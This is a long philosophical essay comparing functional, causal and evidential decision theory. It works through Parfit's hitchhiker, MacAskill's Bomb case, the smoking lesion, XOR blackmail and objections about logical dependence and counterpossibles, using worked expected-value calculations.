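This can't happen to a CDT agent who uses ordinary causation, because the effects of an act come after it. Her do-operator could cut the arrows into the act and then condition on the act, or it could also discard everything she has observed downstream of the act before conditioning. These definitions give the same answer for an act, since she hasn't yet observed anything downstream of it, but different answers for an algorithm's output, which has no date and can influence things she has already seen.

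### Four versions of the operator

Hebbar combines this choice with the choice of whether to cut the incoming arrows at all. Each of the four resulting versions ends by conditioning on the output.

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Keep incoming arrows | Option 3 | Option 4 |

Option 3 is EDT, applied to the algorithm's output. To compare the four, suppose the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. (A perfect driver would never bring a refuser to town, so options 1 and 3 would have the agent condition on something with probability zero.)

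| | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Option 2 | 989.01 | 10 | Pay |
| Option 3 | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Option 4 | 989.01 | 10 | Pay |

Under options 1 and 3, the agent holds fixed that she is in town, so the rescue counts equally towards both outputs and refusing leaves her better off by 1. Under options 2 and 4, she must recalculate the probability of rescue for each output. She has a 99% chance of getting 999 if her algorithm pays and a 1% chance of getting 1,000 if it refuses. Paying has the higher expected value whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

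Cutting the arrows makes no difference here because nothing upstream of her output affects the rescue except through that output. Hebbar is unsure whether option 2 or option 4 is better in general. He thinks option 4 is more likely to recommend cooperating with distant agents who reason alike, but his tentative statement of FDT uses option 2.

### What the agent forgets

The hitchhiker still knows that she is in town, but she doesn't use this knowledge when she works out what each output would lead to.

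Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result in another way. In their formula, an observation is an input to the agent's algorithm, so it determines which output she intervenes on. With transparent boxes, one variable stands for what her algorithm returns when box B is full and another for what it returns when box B is empty. An agent who sees a full box intervenes on the first. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if B were empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, her two values are:

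One-box on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two-box on seeing a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She takes one box whatever *q* is. Even though she can see a million dollars, she evaluates two-boxing by imagining a case in which the box is probably empty.

Schwarz objects that this evaluates an act by looking at cases where nobody performs it. If the hitchhiker's algorithm refuses to pay, the driver probably leaves her in the desert, where she never has the chance to refuse. But in ordinary English, "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true. This is another reason Schwarz wants FDT's supporters to speak only of what would happen if FDT recommended an act.

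Another worry is that an agent who ignores her observations will ignore useful ones. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that she would choose avocado if she judged by her earlier probabilities. Abram Demski replied that those probabilities favor a policy of eating whichever one she turns out to like. If she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado gives her the one she prefers 60% of the time, while choosing by taste gives it to her every time. Options 2 and 4 wouldn't make her ignore what she tasted either, because her choice of sandwich doesn't influence it.

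Forgetting is harder when the downstream fact is logical. Suppose the driver is a robot, and the hitchhiker has worked out by hand that its program returns "rescue" when it examines her. She must forget this result but remember that it depends on her algorithm. Hebbar has no specific method for this, but suggests that she might return to an earlier state of her beliefs or erase particular arguments. She might also take probabilities from an earlier step of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. That step would have to come after she understood how the result depends on her algorithm but before she knew the result, and there may be no such step.

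### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the simulated agent took the right one. The predictor's failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor also wrote a note explaining that the prediction was "right" and that the bomb was therefore in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

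Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. The same is true under options 1 and 3, because she keeps the observation that there is a bomb. Under options 2 and 4, she drops that observation and considers what each output would lead to. If her algorithm returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, so the left box would be empty and she would save $100. So if FDT is formulated so that the hitchhiker pays the driver, it also implies that the agent here should take the box with the bomb.

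MacAskill thinks no recommendation of CDT or EDT is nearly as implausible. He says FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar principle could refer to near-certainty. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), which defends FDT, says much of the criticism of the theory centers on recommendations like this one.

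Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay, because she is certain that she is in town and paying brings her nothing. MacAskill accepts this, so on his view the verdicts in the two cases must be accepted or rejected together. Someone who would pay the driver but avoid the bomb needs a different principle to justify both choices.

Such a principle might use a difference between the two cases. A hitchhiker who follows FDT usually finds herself alive in town, because she is the kind of person who pays, but an agent who follows FDT almost never finds herself looking at the bomb. She might therefore choose to forget an observation only if her policy made it likely. This rule would have her pay the driver and take the right box. But the predictor would foresee her taking the right box and would put a bomb in the left one, so the rule would cost her $100 almost every time.

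### One case in a trillion trillion

FDT's defenders judge taking the left box by what it does across all the cases that the agent might have faced:

| What she does if she sees a bomb | The predictor was right | The predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left box | No bomb; she pays nothing | Bomb; she dies |
| Takes the right box | Bomb; she pays $100 | No bomb; she takes the left box and pays nothing |

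Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case. The expected costs of the two policies are:

Left: 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸

Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100 = almost exactly $100

At the predictor's stated error rate, taking the right box would be the better policy only if she valued her life at more than about $10²⁶. If she valued it at $1,000,000, the right box would be better only if the predictor were wrong more often than about once in 10,000 cases. A commenter on MacAskill's essay thought that an agent who saw the bomb should conclude that she had been misinformed about the predictor, and take the right box. But if she judges by her probabilities before she saw the bomb, such doubts only raise the error rate she should use. With her life valued at $1,000,000, a one-in-a-billion chance that the bomb would be there whatever she chose adds a tenth of a cent to the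 expected cost of taking the left box.

Demski compares an agent who regrets seeing the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The bet was still a good one despite the loss. This is a fair defense of the policy. But the gambler has no choice left once the dice have fallen, while the agent can still take the right-hand box. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying, and the fact that the bet was good doesn't by itself give him a reason to pay.

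Demski's main reply is that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. In Bomb, the process includes the predictor's accuracy, so the case in which the agent sees the bomb and takes it gets a weight of one in a trillion trillion. Schwarz proposes nearly the opposite test, comparing how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, an agent who is already looking at a bomb does far better with CDT. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is the right one, and Demski's principle doesn't show that the agent should care about cases she knows are not hers.

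Some defenders deny that she knows this. In a discussion of a similar case, in which a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, a commenter argued that the person receiving the threat might be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that she probably is if she refuses to pay. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

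### What does the simulation see?

The commenter's reply makes more sense if the predictor runs a conscious simulation, as in Neal's defense of one-boxing. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. A simulated agent who sees an empty left box will take it, since it is free. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even a theory that judges by earlier probabilities can support taking the right box. The predictor never tested how she responds to a bomb, so that response has no influence on the prediction.

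Suppose instead that the simulated agent does see a bomb, and that both instances want the original to do well. Under CDT with thirding, taking either box is then ratifiable. If the agent expects to take the right box, the original will almost certainly face a bomb too, so she is equally likely to be either instance. Taking the left box would save the original $100 if she is the simulation and lose $999,900 if she is the original, for an expected loss of $499,900. But if she expects to take the left box, the original will almost never see a bomb, so if she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation. Taking the right box would then cause a real bomb to be placed in the left box, which the original would take.

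A causal agent who takes the left box on these grounds believes she is in a simulation and that nobody will burn. An FDT agent takes it even if she is certain the bomb is real. A causal agent who cares only about herself takes the right box, for the same reason she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by rewriting the case so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb, without mentioning a simulation. FDT still recommends choosing the bomb, even though the alternative is a box that covers the agent's living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up.

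### Paying because of an earlier commitment

A hitchhiker might reject this reasoning and pay only because she committed to paying before she met the driver. She might also pay because she follows an updateless rule, which tells her to choose using the probabilities she held before an observation. Hebbar allows for both the view that paying is correct because the rescue depends on her output and the view that only a commitment or an updateless rule could justify it.

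The 2026 post about commitment proposes one general promise, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. The hitchhiker pays because the promise covers her case. The agent facing the bomb reasons that her earlier self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning in exchange for saving hours of cleaning, so she keeps the promise and dies. The post claims that this leads to the same choices as FDT without implying that taking the bomb is rational, only that making the promise was. Its author doesn't find this framing the most convincing one.

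MacAskill proposes a similar view he calls global CDT, which uses CDT to assess dispositions as well as acts. On this view, a disposition to pay drivers can be right even though each payment is the wrong act.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who relies on binding has to foresee each problem and may have to spend resources preparing for it. They add that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, although a rational agent should never expect information to leave her worse off. A causal decision theorist can answer that the harm comes from the predictor's knowing how the agent will react to what she sees, not from looking in the box by itself.

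A promise also has to come early enough, as it did for the program that faced a saved copy of itself. If the predictor in Bomb made her prediction before the agent made any promise, CDT gave the agent no reason to make the promise cover this case. The post replies that people almost never face this problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That may be true of people, but it doesn't help the agent in MacAskill's story. She can count the empty box as a benefit of her promise only if she already believes that the prediction depends on her algorithm in some way other than physical causation.

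An agent who follows an updateless rule doesn't need to forget downstream observations, because she sets aside every observation when she values her policies. But she still needs to know what each policy would lead to, which the rule doesn't specify. Logical causation can still contribute here. The post treats what a policy would lead to as a separate question, which remains open however an agent justifies keeping her commitments. For instance, she needs an answer when deciding what to commit to with someone similar but not identical to her.

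An agent could also use option 1, with logical causation but no forgetting, and rely on commitments for the remaining cases. She would cooperate with her twin and take one box when box B is opaque, because in those cases she has observed nothing downstream of her output. She would take both boxes when they are transparent, pay the $100 to avoid the bomb, and pay the driver only if she had bound herself beforehand. Option 1 therefore keeps much of what FDT was meant to achieve without violating Guaranteed Payoffs, but she dies in the desert if she didn't think to bind herself in time.

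### Logical counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. In the logical version, he uses a mathematical fact in place of the coin, such as whether some distant digit of π is even or odd. Suppose an odd digit plays the part of tails. Before she knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth

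0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. She then calculates the digit herself, finds that it is odd, and the predictor asks for his $100.

Forgetting downstream observations doesn't help her here, because the digit of π isn't downstream of her algorithm's output. Under options 2 and 4 she still holds the digit fixed, so paying only costs her $100. Hebbar tells agents not to update on empirical observations, to avoid counting the same evidence twice, but he lets logical arguments change their beliefs to some extent. An agent following his version of FDT therefore refuses to pay unless she adds a separate rule to choose by the probabilities she held before she did the calculation.

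According to the post about commitment, MacAskill's global CDT runs into the same difficulty if the agent didn't foresee the problem. Once she knows that the digit is odd, the world in which she would have won $10,000 was never possible, so a disposition to pay could not have earned her anything. Hebbar doesn't treat the case as a problem for FDT in particular, because CDT and EDT also need an extra rule. But he concedes that his version would be more appealing if logical causation made such a rule unnecessary.

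## Smoking lesion and XOR blackmail

An agent could get most of the benefits of logical causation by following EDT. She would one-box, cooperate with her twin and press the green button. If she also used the probabilities she had before her observations, she would pay the driver who rescued her. EDT needs only conditional probabilities, whereas FDT needs graphs that nobody has a general method for drawing. Defenders of logical causation therefore look for cases where an act is good news but gives the agent no control over what she cares about.

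### The smoking lesion

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described the best-known case in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer too. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

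Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. For EDT, the values are:

V(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

V(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

These are the values of two-boxing and one-boxing with a 99% accurate predictor, and EDT recommends refraining. It would do so even with a much weaker correlation, as long as smokers were at least about a tenth of a percentage point more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion.

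Under CDT, her chance of escaping the cancer is the same for both acts, so smoking is better by $1,000.

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem alike, either smoking and two-boxing or refraining and one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should smoke and one-box. They point out that a CDT agent would sign a contract in advance to take one box, but would refuse one that stopped her smoking, because it wouldn't affect whether she gets cancer. In their view, the problems differ because only Newcomb's involves a predictor working out what her algorithm returns.

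To draw FDT's graph, they assume that the lesion acts through her desires. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. Her desires are an input to her algorithm, so the graph has one output for each set of desires. An agent with the lesion intervenes on the first output, which controls her act only if she has the lesion. Suppose she thinks this is 50% likely, and that without the lesion she would refrain. Then:

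W(smoke) = 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500

W(refrain) = 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

Intervening on her output doesn't change the probability of the lesion, so she smokes. Soares gives the general argument in a conversation on the website of MIRI, the institute where he and Yudkowsky developed FDT. He says an algorithm that others predict does better if it respects what its choices cause, as CDT and FDT do and EDT doesn't, and better still if it also respects logical structure.

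### An agent who notices her own craving

The agent in this calculation weighs smoking at $1,000 without knowing that she wants to smoke. Eells's tickle defence of EDT gives her that knowledge. Suppose she feels a craving that only people with the lesion have. Her chance of cancer is then 99% whether she smokes or not, provided she isn't already certain which she will do:

V(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

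V(refrain) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

EDT now recommends smoking, by the same $1,000 margin as CDT. The craving "screens off" the act, meaning that once the agent knows about the craving, the act is no further evidence about the cancer. An agent who feels no craving can infer that she doesn't have the lesion, and she has no wish to smoke.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections. Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that decision theory should also advise agents who don't know their own beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her desires but not how they lead to her choice, so her choice could still be informative. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a modest defence along these lines. But EDT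 and CDT can still disagree if a predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

This exception helps an EDT agent get Newcomb's million, because EDT would recommend two-boxing if knowing her desires also screened off the prediction. If a lesion affects her choice only through her desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion once she knows them. But a predictor who has simulated her reasoning to its end knows a conclusion she hasn't reached yet, so her choice is still evidence about what he put in the box. An EDT agent who knows her desires can therefore smoke and one-box, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares present as an advantage of FDT.

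### Could anyone face this choice?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT. If the agent belonged to a population of EDT agents, none of them would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The correlation has to come from people who decide in some other way, and the agent must not realise that she differs from them. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, although their abstract counts it as a case where FDT does better than EDT.

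Other writers disagree about what the case is. Participants in the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* couldn't settle whether the agent can check that she enjoys smoking. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to make the case coherent by splitting the agent in two. One part holds her beliefs without access to her utility function. The other part uses those beliefs and the utility function to choose, and the first part can't observe this process. This blocks the tickle defence, but a critic can blame any bad choice on the agent's strange design rather than on EDT.

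Lesions are awkward for FDT as well. Soares and Levinstein point out that a lesion can't directly affect the FDT algorithm's output, because the algorithm's inputs fully determine it. A lesion has to change the inputs, as in the calculation above, or affect the act in some way that bypasses the algorithm.

The second possibility is illustrated by a case from Joyce in which an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. In her country, 20% of people have a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% would shoot, and they always miss, for a payoff of −30. Only 10% of the others would shoot, and they always hit, for a payoff of 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of shooters have the lesion, so the expected value of shooting under EDT is about −16.7, and EDT recommends against it.

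Soares and Levinstein suppose that some people are wired to shoot or abstain regardless of what FDT recommends. The algorithm controls what the rest do, and their chance of having the lesion is still 20%. For them, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside the algorithm's control, much as two-boxers explain their smaller winnings.

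In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar calls the smoking lesion "extremely confusing" and takes no position on it. He doubts whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could be in this situation, and whether EDT is specified well enough to determine what she should do. The answer may depend on how much she knows about her own algorithm and which part of it she identifies with.

### A letter about termites

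In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases against EDT, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. If she expects to take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so EDT values it at −$900 and she takes the $1. But if she had expected to take the $100, EDT would have recommended taking it. Her trouble comes from a bad expectation that confirms itself, as it did for the CDT agent who never pressed the green button.

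XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein introduced in 2015, is harder for EDT. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if she has termites or would pay, but not both (hence "XOR"). The letter explains all this. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor doesn't threaten to do anything to the house.

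Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor is never wrong. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, by a margin of $999,000. Under CDT, her probability of having termites is the same whether she pays or not, so paying makes her $1,000 worse off.

To see what paying achieves, imagine 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. In each group, 10% have termites.

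| | Those who would pay | Those who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters to houses with termites | 0 | 100 |
| Letters to houses without termites | 900 | 0 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $900,000 | $0 |
| Total loss | $100,900,000 | $100,000,000 |

Both groups have the same number of infested houses. Being willing to pay only moves the letters from the infested houses to the sound ones, where the owners send the predictor $900,000. FDT gives the same comparison for one homeowner, with an expected loss of $100,900 if her algorithm pays and $100,000 if it refuses. (Soares and Levinstein say that a payer with termites loses $1,001,000, but the predictor wouldn't send her the letter, so she would have nothing to pay.)

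Among people who receive letters, however, the payers look better off, losing $1,000 each while the refusers lose $1,000,000 each. An EDT agent can ask the refusers why they aren't rich, as one-boxers ask two-boxers. The refusers can reply that being a refuser determined which of them received letters, not which of them had termites.

EDT also recommends paying a predictor who is sometimes wrong. If he forecasts a homeowner's response with 99% accuracy, whether or not she has termites, then once she has the letter she expects to lose about $2,100 if she pays and $917,000 if she refuses.

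The tickle defence doesn't help here. Her wish to pay or refuse is unrelated to the termites, and before the letter came, her response was no evidence about them. The letter creates the correlation because its arrival depends on both the termites and her response. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she will pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, so that EDT can't evaluate it. They cite Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the right theory if it works only when someone else has already picked the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

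### News management without a predictor

Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for it, because FDT also recommends one-boxing without managing the news. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge and offer a case they consider stronger because it has no predictor.

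Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). They then show him a light twice and erase his memory in between. Each light is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well. He is certain that he would make the same choice each time, and he now sees a red light. Paying can't change how the coin landed. It only makes a later red light less informative, so seeing red is weaker evidence that he will be tortured.

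Whether EDT recommends paying depends on John's self-locating beliefs, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge. If he thirds, his probability of torture is 90% when he refuses and about 87% when he pays, so he pays. If he halves by the rule that Briggs describes for Sleeping Beauty, the probability is about 84% either way, so he keeps his dollar. Briggs's argument about bets already gave EDT agents a reason to halve. John's case is therefore a problem mainly for EDT agents who third. The termite letter is stronger evidence against EDT because it doesn't depend on whether agents should third or halve.

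### Refusing without logical causation

Even so, an EDT agent can refuse to pay when the letter arrives if she follows an updateless rule. Before it arrives, her policy is no evidence about whether she has termites. She expects to lose $100,900 if her policy is to pay and $100,000 if it is to refuse, just as under FDT. The case therefore counts against using EDT after updating on the letter, but it doesn't show that she needs logical causation.

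Logical causation doesn't guarantee that she refuses either. Her algorithm's output is one of the causes of the letter. If she cuts the arrows into that output but keeps the letter as evidence (option 1 in Parfit's hitchhiker), then supposing that she pays still implies that she has no termites, so she pays. To refuse, she has to forget the letter, as the hitchhiker forgets that she is in town. Options 2 and 4 both make her forget it, so they agree here.

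The graph can also lead her to pay. One attempt to combine CDT with a logical inductor requires the agent to treat an event as an effect of her act if conditioning on the event changes the probability she gives to the act. The commenter tetraspace grouping suggests that this is why such an agent pays in XOR blackmail. Once she has the letter, learning whether there are termites would tell her whether she will pay, so she has to treat the termites as an effect of her choice.

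### A proof instead of a letter

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a logical version of XOR blackmail that is harder to avoid by not updating on observations. Very early in life, before she has heard of updateless rules, the agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money isn't logically upstream of dying. She must then decide whether to burn it.

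If she values her life at $1,000,000, she loses $10 conditional on burning the money and $1,000,000 conditional on keeping it, so EDT recommends burning it. According to Hebbar, option 4 does too, but option 2 doesn't.

A simple graph can explain the difference. Suppose some earlier fact determines both whether she burns the money and whether she dies. Because that fact isn't downstream of her choice, neither option makes her forget its connection with the two outcomes. Under option 4, she keeps the arrow from the earlier fact to her output, so she can reason from burning the money back to the fact and then forward to surviving. Under option 2, she cuts that arrow, so her probability of dying is the same whatever she does, and burning the money only costs her $10.

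Under option 2, she therefore considers burning the money and dying anyway, which she has proved won't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for relying on impossible cases like this. A defender of option 2 can reply that FDT should rule out only the mismatches that depend on her output, and that her death doesn't depend on it.

One of several responses Hebbar considers is to reject the case. In the termite version, the agent learns of the connection by updating on a message from a trustworthy predictor, but he rules out such updates for both FDT and EDT. Without such an update, it is hard to see how she could prove this connection between burning the money and dying unless one depended logically on the other. He adds that someone might still want an answer even if the case is impossible, on the grounds that what is right in an imaginable situation shouldn't depend on whether it can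 arise.

Someone with strong evidential intuitions might burn the money. Another agent might keep it because she would have wanted to commit to keeping it before she knew the proof, even though she hadn't yet adopted an updateless rule. Hebbar suggests she might count herself as having made that commitment without knowing the proof, if she thinks of her knowledge as very small and excluding her memories. Or she might keep the money just because burning it wouldn't cause her to survive.

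Only this last reason requires logical causation. An EDT agent can also reject the case, or keep the money because of an earlier commitment. Hebbar wants a decision theory to be right for the right reason, but he is very unsure whether his own intuitions are evidential or based on logical causation. The remaining disagreement is thus much narrower than the smoking lesion suggests, at least for an agent who knows her own desires and uses her earlier probabilities to choose.

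The case for keeping the money is also weaker than the case for ignoring the termite letter. Refusing to pay saves money across all the homeowners who might have received letters, but there is no similar group of people for whom the proof came out differently. To compare across such cases, the agent would have to assign probabilities to mathematical claims she now knows are false. If she relies on logical causation alone, she has to be sure that no causal arrow runs from burning the money to surviving, even though she has a proof that she will survive if she burns it.

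## A calculator with reversed signs and the definition of logical dependence

So far, an FDT agent has started with a finished graph, in which arrows run from her algorithm's output to everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence by comparing the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can infer what the other displays, although neither affects the other.

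In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill asks what makes it true that two calculators compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, so it computes a different function. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in a different notation.

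MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right, because the physical process is the same under both. He applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how one interprets its symbols, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

### Does the function have to be the same?

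A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that it is enough for the two algorithms to be isomorphic, meaning that their steps and outputs match one to one. If the simulation works in French, either the agent's algorithm returns "one-box" and the simulation returns "une boîte", or they return "two-box" and "deux boîtes". The first pair is better for her, whatever one calls the relation between the algorithms. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but neither affects how much money she gets.

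One can also answer MacAskill without deciding whether the calculators compute the same function, by drawing the sum as a node with an arrow to each display. If the sum were 7337, our calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337, however people read the sign. Similarly, if a simulation prints "two" when it one-boxes, and the predictor fills box B when he sees "two", then box B is full when the agent's algorithm one-boxes. An FDT agent needs to know what would change along with her output, and here that doesn't depend on the notation.

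MacAskill gives a harder case. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if one can map its physical states onto the algorithm's steps. Many such maps are possible, so very many processes count as running very many algorithms at once. If some process underlying the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy. The agent would have to take that into account when choosing her boxes.

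Demski, who defends FDT in the comments, agrees that a good account must avoid this result and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. A natural restriction is to count a map only if it also works for other inputs. The economy would then have to go through the steps that the algorithm would take if box A held $2,000. This rules out most coincidences but may also rule out a predictor whose model of the agent is accurate only for the choice she actually faces.

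Demski also thinks we need facts about computation for other purposes. If whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it carries out, there has to be some fact about which computations it carries out. But someone who agrees could accept borderline cases of suffering and still want a decision theory that specifies how many boxes to take.

### A predictor who goes by nationality

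In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English. A different predictor might paint the transparent box green because he knows that green is the agent's favorite color and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. Neither predictor does anything like running the agent's algorithm, so FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends taking both boxes.

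MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was meant to motivate it. He doesn't think the appeal of one-boxing depended on how the predictor worked. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the play-money rounds, in which the million was there every time he took one box.

Several defenders reply that two-boxing is plainly right here. The agent's nationality determines what is in the box, and she can't change it by leaving $1,000 behind. Neal gave the same advice about predictors who use church membership lists. This answer is consistent, but anyone who one-boxes just because one-boxers get rich will agree with FDT only about some predictors.

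Demski has some sympathy with the objection and thinks FDT may two-box more often than it should, but also suggests that the statistics might depend partly on the agent's reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots, including the agent, read a certain fairy tale as children and two-box because of it. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, perhaps theirs would have too, and the share of Scots who one-box would have been, say, 70% instead of 60%. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot whenever most Scots one-box, he would have filled it either way, so she should still two-box. If he instead fills it with a probability equal to the share who one-box, her one-boxing would add $100,000 to the box's expected contents, so she should one-box.

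### When a small physical difference changes the advice

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose a physical condition like the smoking lesion makes people one-box and also mechanically puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose a person checks for the condition and puts the money in if he finds it. If this makes him a predictor, FDT recommends one-boxing, although he has only taken over one step in the mechanism. He might barely understand what he is doing, or the condition might gradually become more complicated until it amounts to a model of the agent, and at some point a tiny change would switch FDT's advice.

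A commenter who works at MIRI denied that the first change makes any difference, arguing that whether a person or a mechanism responds to the condition, it is upstream of the agent's choice, so she should two-box in both cases. But Newcomb's predictor also examines something upstream of her choice, her brain, before he works out what she will do. So the second series of cases, in which what happens to the condition becomes more and more like working out her choice, remains.

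Other commenters replied that any theory that picks the best option will sometimes switch abruptly. If one hotel's price rises a cent at a time, at some point a traveller will choose another. For Newcomb's problem, let *d* be the amount by which an output of "one-box" raises the probability that box B is full. Under FDT, the gain from one-boxing is

$1,000,000 × d − $1,000

The advice switches when *d* reaches 0.001. If *d* rises gradually as the condition becomes more like a predictor, the switch is harmless because the two options are then worth almost the same. But if *d* jumps from 0 to 0.98 as soon as the process counts as running her algorithm, one small physical change raises the gain from −$1,000 to $979,000. The hotel comparison doesn't justify a jump like that. FDT can avoid it only if dependence comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to measure those degrees.

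### Supposing that a function has another output

To measure *d*, the agent has to know what would follow if her algorithm returned something else. The algorithm has only one output for a given input, so one of the two conditionals she considers is a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" clause is logically impossible.

In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so when A is impossible, the conditional is true for every B. The usual theory of counterfactuals gives the same result. It counts the conditional as true if B holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, no world can make the conditional false. That is why Schwarz could object that box B would be both empty and full if the algorithm returned the output it doesn't in fact give.

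MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature and no atoms, because physics relies on mathematics. If the agent imagines a world like that whenever she considers the output her algorithm doesn't give, she won't learn anything about what the boxes would contain.

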